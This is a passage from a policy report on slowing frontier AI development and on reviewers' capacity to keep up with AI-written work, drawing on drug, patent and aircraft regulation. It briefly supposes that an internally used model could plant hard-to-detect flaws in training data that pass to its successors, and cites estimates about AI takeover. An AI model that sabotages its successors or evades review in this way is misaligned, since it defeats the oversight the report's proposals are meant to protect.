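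Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit tied more closely to oversight. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but warn that companies could game the measure. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure would not capture advances made after pretraining.

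### How much time the measures buy

The six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, according to the median estimate that Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate understates the effect slightly. The effect is small because staff and agents keep looking for better methods while the pretraining run waits, and the run can use whatever they find when it starts.

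Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible, since Anthropic can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The 2-to-3-day figure also doesn't measure the benefit of better security and alignment, which was the purpose of the delay.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. In the same forecasts, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

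Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each generation of models helps build the next, so the lost time accumulates. But researchers lose only part of each wait, because they can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

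The mathematician Olle Häggström considers such delays hopelessly small and thinks companies should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once rapid self-improvement begins. Even if all research stopped for 14 days after each one, the total delay would be 84 days.

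Limits on computing would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up a more durable regime.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, since a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more lasting benefits. These forecasts all come from the AI Futures Project or, in Gould and Bostock's case, rely on its model, so they don't confirm one another independently.

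The forecasts concern the arrival of powerful AI, but a rough calculation shows how the measures might affect the amount reviewers have to read. Larsen and Dean give an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to about 20%. If its code output fell in proportion, an eightfold rise in volume would instead be 2.5-fold.

If output depended only on the model in use and tripled every year, as code output per Anthropic engineer did in the year to March 2026, engineers restricted to nine-month-old models would produce a little under half as much as with the newest ones. A 14-day wait for new models would cut output by only about 4%. With either delay, output would keep growing, so reviewers would fall behind again unless review capacity grew as fast.

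Taking time or computing away from capabilities research may not be the most efficient way to improve safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, which rules out a long slowdown. It also concerns the computing available for safety research, and more computing can't give engineers more hours for review.

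### Why a gate at public release comes too late

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a release keeps the public from misusing a new model, but the company can still use the model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next one.

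Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before deciding whether to release it, and one team merges 2,400 of the model's changes a week. By the time of the decision, the team will have merged about 31,000 changes. If the model put a flaw into the training data in its first week, a successor may already have been trained on that data, and refusing to release the original model would not remove the flaw from the successor. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws may be impossible to detect.

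A gate must therefore come before internal use to catch these faults. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step.

The nine-month lag could reverse the usual order, so that customers get a model before the company's own researchers may use it for AI research. Many more people would then have a chance to find its faults before it could affect its successors. But the public would also be exposed to a model that the company had used less itself, and that risk outweighs the benefit if the main danger is misuse.

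### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that work continue only if the people responsible for it can explain it. They argue that no earlier pacing proposal requires this. In their scheme, auditors examine a "contribution", which might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a model is trained. It may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

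The auditors would preferably come from outside the company and have the technical skills of its own experts. They follow its code, experiments, use of computing and upcoming release decisions. Within a fixed budget of audits, they choose contributions that are important or new, or that show warning signs such as the drop in review comments seen in open-source projects. They also choose some at random to track trends. They study each contribution without telling the team. Unless they picked a case at random, they may drop it if the records already show good understanding or the risk is low, but they must explain the decision in a written screening report.

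The audit resembles a thesis defence. The team gets short notice, so that members can't learn the material in the meantime, and the meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain what their work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it. The auditors can follow up on any answer that sounds rehearsed.

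Each important aspect of the work needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it, but no one person has to know everything. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process, and know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

The auditors then give one of three grades. A pass may come with optional recommendations. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less critical area and must close it by a deadline. A team fails if it has even one critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in an important area. If the meeting isn't held in time, the contribution is frozen as if it had failed until the meeting happens.

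After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. Work can resume once the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

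Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If they or their managers still disagree, they can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board can order a second audit, but it should rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, because the team could study for a second one. Any pause stays in force during the appeal, so a company can't use the appeal to release on time.

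The audits would limit the volume of work indirectly. A team that might have to explain its work has a reason to take on only as much as its members can understand. That reason is weaker when an audit is less likely. If a company completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and audits 17 at random, each has a 1.7% chance of being selected, so the penalties for failing an audit have to be serious.

### How many audits are enough

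Suppose a team would fail an audit on a fraction *f* of its contributions. As with random samples of low-risk code changes, the probability *D* that *n* independent audits detect at least one failure is

*D = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the number of audits needed:

*n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)*

For a 99% chance of detection at a failure rate of 25%,

*n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = −4.605 / −0.2877 ≈ 16.01*

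Sixteen audits fall just short of 99%, so the company needs 17. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for other cases:

| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of contributions, so if output rises eightfold and the failure rate stays the same, 17 audits still have a 99% chance of exposing the problem. The same number of auditors can therefore monitor a rapidly growing volume of work, whereas a team that reviews a fixed share of it would need more reviewers. But the chance of examining any particular contribution falls as output rises.

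A clean record is also less reassuring than the 99% figure makes it seem. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 17 audits would still come out clean about 17% of the time. If the true rate were 25% but auditors recognised only half of the failures, they would find failures in only 12.5% of cases, and the company would need 35 audits for the same 99% chance of finding at least one.

### An untried scheme

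Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier company, and Bodkin and colleagues say the standards for grading them are immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. It would take two outside auditors about 1,000 hours in total and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate with 99% probability would take auditors about 4,100 hours.

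The pilot would test whether two auditors who grade the same meeting separately agree at least 90% of the time. It could not show whether the audits reliably detect poor understanding, because a run of clean results might mean that the staff understood their work or that the auditors asked the wrong questions. Independence would also be difficult to secure, because few organisations have the necessary expertise, there are few frontier companies to audit, and an auditor that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would eventually require audits by accredited outsiders, partly because competition could lead companies to weaken voluntary ones. The pilot would include no binding commitment to pause, so it would not test whether a company would hold back a valuable model because its engineers couldn't explain how they had built it.

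## Whether faster review misses more: drugs and patents

AI companies publish almost nothing about how long their reviewers spend on each piece of work or how much they miss. Two US agencies have longer and more open records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, and the Patent and Trademark Office decides which inventions get patents. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA more reviewers and stricter deadlines at the same time. Patent examiners, by contrast, get fewer hours per application when they are promoted, so researchers can study the effect of review time while little else changes.

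### How drug review became slow

A 1938 law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them sell the drug after 60 days if the agency did not object. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly objected to thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because the safety data were insufficient. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

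Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a new drug works. The amendments also ended the rule that let a new drug go on sale if the reviewer ran out of time, so drugs now had to wait until the FDA approved them. Reviewers had far more to read, because companies had to submit large clinical trials.

In the early 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and found that British patients had got many of them earlier. He called the American delay the "drug lag". In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 amendments, and argued that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from the proof of effectiveness. Critics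 replied that the number had begun to fall before the amendments.

The debate over the drug lag was hard to settle because the lag's victims were hard to identify. Doctors can often name the patients whom a bad drug has injured, but rarely those who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. An FDA official therefore risked more by approving a bad drug than by delaying a good one. Managers at an AI company face the opposite imbalance, since they notice every week of delay but may never learn about a fault that a reviewer missed.

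The AIDS epidemic drew attention to the patients harmed by slow drug review. In October 1988, protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Drug companies also wanted faster decisions. The FDA said it needed more staff, but Congress was reluctant to fund them with tax money.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required drug companies to pay a fee when they applied for approval, whatever the FDA then decided, along with annual fees for their factories and products. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in the first year and had passed $4 million by 2025. The fees had to add to existing taxpayer funding for drug review, so Congress couldn't use them to justify cutting it.

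In return, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications by set deadlines. By 1997 it was to take 6 months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to 10 months that year (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug. It can refuse the application and explain what is missing, and the company can then try again.

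No law forces the FDA to meet the deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate new goals. If the FDA kept missing its deadlines, it would be in a weak bargaining position. Critics warned from the start that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates.

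The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the number of people working on drug review at the FDA rose by 77% in the first eight years. Fees covered about half the cost of drug review by 2002 and about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs by the early 2020s.

Approvals became much faster, although the size of the change depends on what one counts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), gives recent figures. (The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees.)

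| Measure | Before or near the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time, as reported by KFF Health News | 33 months in 1991 | 19 months in 2001 |
| Median approval time for standard new drugs, from the General Accounting Office | About 27 months in 1993 | About 14 months in 2001 |
| Review time, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Average of over 29 months in 1992 | Median of 12 months (standard) and 8 months (priority) in 2026 |
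| New drugs approved first in the United States, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce | About 30% in 1992 | About 70% in 2026 |

The average is higher than the median because a few applications take many years, so the Chamber's comparison somewhat overstates the improvement.

The latest median approval times are about as long as the review goals allow. For most new drugs, the review period now starts 60 days after the application arrives, so the 10-month and 6-month goals amount to about 12 and 8 months from submission.

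Shorter approval times don't prove that reviewers spent less time on each drug, because an application can sit in a queue for months before anyone opens it. Waits fall steeply once a busy office has spare capacity. If reviewers were busy 95% of the time and the FDA added 77% more of them, the same workload would keep them busy only 54% of the time. Most of the waiting would disappear even if each review took as many hours as before.

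The General Accounting Office found that as drug review grew, staff and funding for the FDA's other work shrank. Until the 2002 renewal, the FDA couldn't spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so its ability to catch problems that reviewers had missed didn't grow along with its ability to approve drugs.

### Whether more bad drugs got through

Counts of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons give a rough answer. According to the General Accounting Office, companies eventually withdrew 3.10% of the new drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. These rates are similar, but within the second period the rate rose from 1.56% for drugs approved in the first four years to 5.34% for those approved in the last four. Withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs can change whether the law looks harmless or dangerous, depending on which years one compares.

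Drug withdrawals also depend on how much reviewers know about a drug's use abroad. When other countries approved most drugs first, the FDA could often see how patients there had fared. Once most drugs came to the United States first, it had less of this evidence. This change could cause a rise in safety problems even if reviews were as thorough as before.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. Their data covered new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient the FDA hadn't approved before) reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that after 1992 approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadlines. They then compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

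The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least one form of the drug, such as a particular strength of tablet.

These estimates are very imprecise. The odds ratio for withdrawals is 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If companies withdraw 2% of the drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 5.5 means they withdraw about 10% of those approved just before a deadline, but the interval corresponds to a range of 2.6% to 36%.

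Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA challenged the data in a letter to the journal. They said the researchers had misclassified some approvals, and that the link was no longer statistically significant after the agency corrected the errors. Carpenter's team replied that drugs approved just before deadlines still had more safety problems in the corrected data. In 2012 Carpenter and different co-authors published a longer analysis, which again linked these approvals to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. It also used records from the FDA's outside advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines might cut short discussion late in a review.

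Even if the data are correct, hurried review is only one possible cause of the worse safety record of drugs approved just before the deadline. Easy cases may get approved early, leaving the difficult drugs to pile up near the deadline. Drugs approved after the deadline are a better comparison, since they were probably at least as difficult and their reviewers had more time. But many of them were approved late because the FDA had refused them once and the companies had come back with more evidence. Their better safety record could be due to the extra evidence, the extra time or both.

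In a 2008 study of drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, the economist Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions, after adjusting for other differences between the drugs. The adjustment matters because the FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for patients with serious illnesses, who have more complications anyway. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug and whether their doctors report the reactions.

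Neither study counts the patients whom faster approval helped. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two co-authors tried to estimate this benefit in 2008. They estimated that the fee law had produced $14 billion to $31 billion of benefits for patients and drug companies, mostly from earlier sales, which they converted to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that reached the market under the law and were later withdrawn.

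Philipson and colleagues calculated the years of life gained by dividing an economic benefit by $100,000, a conventional value for a year of life, rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They deliberately overestimated the years lost by blaming the fee law for every withdrawal and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody, but they did not count harm from drugs that stayed on the market with stronger warnings. Even so, their results suggest that a faster process can miss more problems and still do more good than harm if what it approves is usually valuable.

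### Separating staff from deadlines

The fees brought more staff and stricter deadlines in the same year, so comparing drugs from before and after 1992 can't show which of the two caused a change. The withdrawal counts and the estimate of life-years both have this problem, because they reflect the combined effect of the staff and the deadlines.

A 2003 study by Carpenter and colleagues separates out some of the effect of staffing on approval times, though it did not measure safety. They used changes in the size of the FDA's staff, including those before 1992, and found that the level of funding for staff influenced approval times more than whether the money came from companies or taxpayers. This suggests that extra reviewers accounted for much of the speedup, and that the deadlines mattered less than they seemed to.

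The 2008 study of approval timing comes closest to isolating the effect of deadlines, because nearly all the drugs it compared for safety went through the same agency under the same law. Extra reviewers would have helped with early and late decisions alike, so added staff can't easily explain why drugs approved just before a deadline had worse safety records. Olson's results concern the speed of review, which could come from either deadlines or added staff.

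The findings are compatible. More staff may have shortened the queue without making the average review worse, while the deadlines led to poor decisions on some difficult drugs. At ten months, a reviewer with one unanswered safety question can approve the drug, refuse it or miss the goal. The goal allows one late decision in ten, so if the FDA decides on 50 new drugs in a year and eight of them raise questions that need more time, it can be late on five but has to decide on the other three by the deadline.

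### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has since lost many of the people the fees helped it hire. In the spring of 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the agency, set out to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It promised to spare drug reviewers, but layoffs and early retirement offers led to a wider exodus. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). One lawyer who advises companies expected the shortage to last.

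The FDA has mostly kept meeting its review deadlines despite losing staff. According to its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024. It was meeting eight of ten for those received in fiscal 2025, and all its decisions so far on new molecular entities had been on time. These figures run only to the end of September 2025, when many applications were still under review, so later results may be worse.

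Reviewers may have worked longer hours or dropped less urgent tasks, or they may have examined each application less closely. A deadline record can't show which happened. The FDA also reports the average staff hours spent on each type of application, which could reveal a fall in time per application. Code review at AI companies would be easier to judge if the companies published similar figures.

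While it was losing staff, the FDA promised much faster decisions on a few drugs. In June 2025 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, announced a pilot of national priority vouchers. A drug that served one of five national priorities could get a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The priorities included public health crises, affordable prices, and manufacturing in the United States.

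The FDA awarded vouchers for 22 drugs and had approved 12 of them by November 2026, in several cases at least eight months sooner than usual. Reviewers could start on parts of an application before the rest arrived. A team made a recommendation, a council of senior staff from different fields discussed it, and the part of the FDA responsible for the drug made the final decision under the usual legal standards.

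A much shorter review can be just as careful. Suppose a drug needs 1,600 hours of work. Five reviewers who each give it one day a week will take 40 weeks. If they work on it full-time, they will take eight. Other companies' drugs then have to wait, unless the FDA has reviewers to spare, which it didn't in 2026. A short deadline also leaves little time for a reviewer to ask the company for another analysis and think about the answer.

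Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, doubted that the timeline was realistic. RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation, quotes him in *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program* as calling it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Other critics worried that companies had won vouchers by agreeing to President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. No one can yet say whether the vouchers let more unsafe drugs through, because with 12 approvals, even a perfect safety record would be consistent with a failure rate of more than 20%.

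The programme may already be over. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. According to McGovern, Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the pilot and that career scientists were again in charge of the timelines, but HHS says the pilot continues. The FDA still has no permanent commissioner, and the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November. *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that analysts said this shouldn't disrupt the agency.

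The FDA has also tried to save reviewers' time with AI. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, a language-model assistant that can summarise reports of adverse reactions and help review study plans. The next month, CNN reported that employees had found made-up studies in Elsa's output. If reviewers have to check that each cited study exists, they lose some of the time Elsa saves them.

### What the next fee renewal would change

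The fee law expires on 30 September 2027. According to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page, the agency will need new legislation to keep collecting fees. In August 2026 the FDA published the terms it had negotiated with the industry for 2028 to 2032. It must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027.

The proposed PDUFA VIII agreement would keep the existing review timelines, as the industry association BIO notes in *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026). But the FDA could extend a deadline once, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If the danger is that a deadline forces a decision while a safety question is still open, this extension addresses it directly. It would also cause much less delay than a longer deadline for every drug, because reviewers would need it only for the difficult ones. Its value will depend on how freely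 reviewers can use it, since an agency that wants to look punctual may discourage them from doing so.

The FDA would also set money aside to bring its drug-review staff back to the fiscal 2025 level, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Negotiators agreed that certain reserves should pay only for hiring and keeping review staff, RAPS reports. This would restore lost capacity without expanding it, so if companies use AI to find and test more drugs, the same number of reviewers will face more applications.

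Overall, base fee revenue would fall slightly, by about $48 million, mainly because the FDA expects to save $56 million on administration. A contractor would look for further savings by March 2029, and the FDA could then lower the fees from fiscal 2030. AZBio's *FDA Takes The Next Step In The PDUFA VIII Process*, from an Arizona trade association, lists the use of AI in regulatory work among the renewal's aims. If AI tools save time, the FDA could let reviewers read difficult applications more closely, but the proposed terms make it easier to pass the savings on to the companies.

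A separate outside assessment will study the FDA's first-round reviews of applications. Of the applications it accepted for review in fiscal 2024, the FDA had approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA at first refuses too many drugs that it later approves, often because of problems at a factory. Some of these refusals are avoidable delays, and pre-application meetings about factories could prevent them. But a rising first-round approval rate could mean either that companies are sending better applications or that reviewers are asking fewer questions. The assessment would be more informative if it also counted later safety problems with the approved drugs.

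### Patent examiners who lose time on promotion

Patent review provides a cleaner test of how time per item matters. An examiner reads an application, searches for similar earlier inventions (prior art), and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. This takes 19 hours on average, including arguments with the applicant's lawyer. The applicant gets the patent unless the examiner can set out a reason to refuse it, so running out of time favors approval, as it did for FDA reviewers before 1962.

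The patent office expects senior examiners to work faster. Wasserman told the Senate that each promotion on the federal pay scale cuts the hours an examiner gets for an application by about 10% to 15%. An examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as much time as one at GS-7.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts as a natural experiment. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onward and closed by July 2012, to about 9,000 examiners and followed each examiner through successive promotions. The table gives the hours for one of the least complex fields and one of the most complex, and the change in the share of applications that the same examiner granted.

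| Pay grade | Hours per application, simple tools | Hours per application, AI | Grant rate compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | n/a |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 |

Frakes and Wasserman estimated that the increase in the grant rate by GS-14 was 10.8 points after separating out the effect of years on the job, and 9.3 points among examiners they could follow through every grade from GS-7 to GS-14. They also estimated that giving every examiner the hours allotted at GS-7 would lower the overall grant rate from 68% to about 54%, or 56,000 fewer patents for every 400,000 applications.

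Examiners also searched less. The share of a patent's prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant (about 55% on average overall) fell by 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. This measure is crude because it covers only applications that ended in a patent. Rejections for obviousness fell too, by a little over 4 points from about 45% of all grounds for rejection. These rejections take the most work because the examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions and explain why combining them would have been obvious.

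### Why lost time is the likeliest cause

Promotion changes more than the time an examiner is allowed per application, so Frakes and Wasserman had to rule out other explanations. They compared each examiner only with the same person at other grades, so the results don't simply reflect lenient people rising faster. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners are unlikely to get better inventions. The researchers also checked whether the mix of large and small applicant organisations, which examiners can't influence, changed with grade. It hardly changed from GS-12 upwards but shifted slightly at the lower grades.

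Growing experience doesn't explain the pattern either. Within a grade, examiners get older and better paid but still get the same hours per application. Their grant rates eventually fell within each grade, then jumped again at the next promotion. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they entered the grade, and they also found more inventions obvious. Practice seems to help examiners find reasons to refuse applications, until the next promotion cuts some of the time they need to do so.

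Less supervision is a more serious alternative explanation. Two of the later promotions let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, so examiners might grant more patents because nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such change. Supervisors may still have relaxed their checks informally, but that would probably have reduced all kinds of rejection. Instead, the time-consuming kinds fell most, and rejections because an invention wasn't useful or wasn't the kind of thing the law lets people patent didn't fall at all.

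Frakes and Wasserman (2017) themselves cautioned the patent office that separating the effects of experience and promotion is very difficult, particularly at the lower grades, where most examiners stay only briefly. The results are more reliable for later promotions, because examiners vary in how long they stay in each grade.

### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

A higher grant rate doesn't by itself show a higher escape rate, because examiners with plenty of time might refuse good inventions that hurried examiners rightly let through. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and look for signs that the extra patents were worse than the rest.

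Their best evidence is that owners were less likely to pay to renew patents granted by senior examiners. The estimated renewal rate fell by 22 percentage points after four years and by 42 after eight. Both falls look too large, however. If a senior examiner grants 73 of every 100 applications and would have granted 54 with a junior's hours, the extra patents make up 26% of the total. Even if owners abandoned all of the extra patents, the overall renewal rate could fall by at most 26 points, so something else must account for part of the eight-year fall.

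Citations by later inventors, another sign of a patent's value, give weaker support. Patents that examiners granted after their first few promotions were cited more often than those they had granted at GS-7, but patents granted at GS-14 showed no clear difference from the GS-7 ones. So the study is strong evidence that examiners grant more patents when they have less time, but weaker evidence about how many of those grants are mistakes.

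Some people reject the idea that bad patents are a major problem. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) calls the proposal for more examination time "seemingly innocuous" but argues that its "bad patents" premise has done the US patent system a lot of harm. The legal scholar Mark Lemley raised a different objection in 2001, arguing that few patents ever matter commercially, so the patent office may be right to examine them all cheaply and let courts look harder at the few that people fight over. Frakes and Wasserman later replied that the lawsuits cost more than the extra examination would.

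Lemley's argument applies to AI-written code only if someone will examine the code more closely later, before a fault does serious damage. This may happen with a bug in an internal website, which users will soon report, but it is much less likely with a flaw in training data.

The patent office also has a financial reason to grant patents. Wasserman testified that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination, and that the office makes up much of the difference with fees it collects only on granted patents. The Hamilton Project (2023) describes a proposal by Frakes and Wasserman to raise examination fees, abolish the fee for issuing a patent, and give examiners more time, especially senior examiners. FDA application fees don't create this incentive, because a company pays them whether or not it gets an approval.

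### More reviewers or less time per item

The two cases favour adding reviewers over cutting the time spent on each item. As the FDA's staff grew, waits became much shorter, and withdrawals over the first eight years stayed close to their earlier rate. The clearest warning in the drug data concerns decisions close to a deadline, when a reviewer can't take extra time even if the agency has hired more staff. After several promotions, patent examiners had about half as much time per application, and their grant rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher.

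The outcome when time runs out may matter as much as the number of hours. A patent examiner has to justify a refusal but not a grant. If an FDA reviewer refuses a drug or misses the deadline, the company can't sell it until it is approved. Code review also holds work back until someone approves it, but in practice it is more like patent review, because only an objection needs an explanation. An AI company that wants rushed reviewers to err on the side of caution could require them to give reasons for approvals too.

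Both agencies also had years to adjust. The FDA took eight years to expand its drug-review staff by 77%, and patent examiners spent years in the top grade before their grant rates came down again. At Anthropic, merged code per engineer rose eightfold in about two years. If an AI company's output grew eightfold while its review capacity grew by 77%, and people still reviewed everything, the time per item would fall by 78%. That is a much larger cut than the halving patent examiners faced, and no study of drugs or patents shows how reviewers perform with so little time.

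## What happens when the reviewed company does the checking: aircraft and meat

A regulator that can't hire enough reviewers can have a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, an arrangement called delegation. This eases the shortage of reviewer time, because a company's staff usually grows with its output, and those employees already know the product. But they depend on the company for pay and promotion. US aircraft certification has used delegation for decades, and US slaughterhouses now do some of the sorting that government inspectors used to do.

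### Why the FAA relies on manufacturers' engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every US-made aircraft before anyone can sell it for use in the country. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes this to the FAA's limited staff and to manufacturers' engineers knowing the product better than anyone in government. Other countries' aviation authorities delegate too. The FAA delegated more as aircraft became more complex, and in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

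The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a system it created in 2005, it authorises companies instead, and an experienced company can choose its own representatives. Boeing's managers became intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce how many questions the specialists had to answer. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

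The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees for about 1,500 company representatives. Only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. They had to cover five families of aircraft, with two technical staff assigned to each. In 2015 government auditors found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors rather than problems that could endanger an aircraft.

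The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep anything new or critical to safety. For the 737 MAX, an updated version of a 1960s airliner, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### How the 737 MAX software passed review

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even if the angle was normal.

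The House committee found that Boeing's representatives knew about several of the dangers.

| Year | What a representative knew or asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four representatives learned of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
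| 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed |
| 2015 | Could the failure of a single sensor trigger MCAS? | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| 2016 | Could pilots cope if MCAS activated repeatedly? | Boeing made minor adjustments, and the representative did not tell the FAA |
| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering them, and the representative did not tell the FAA |

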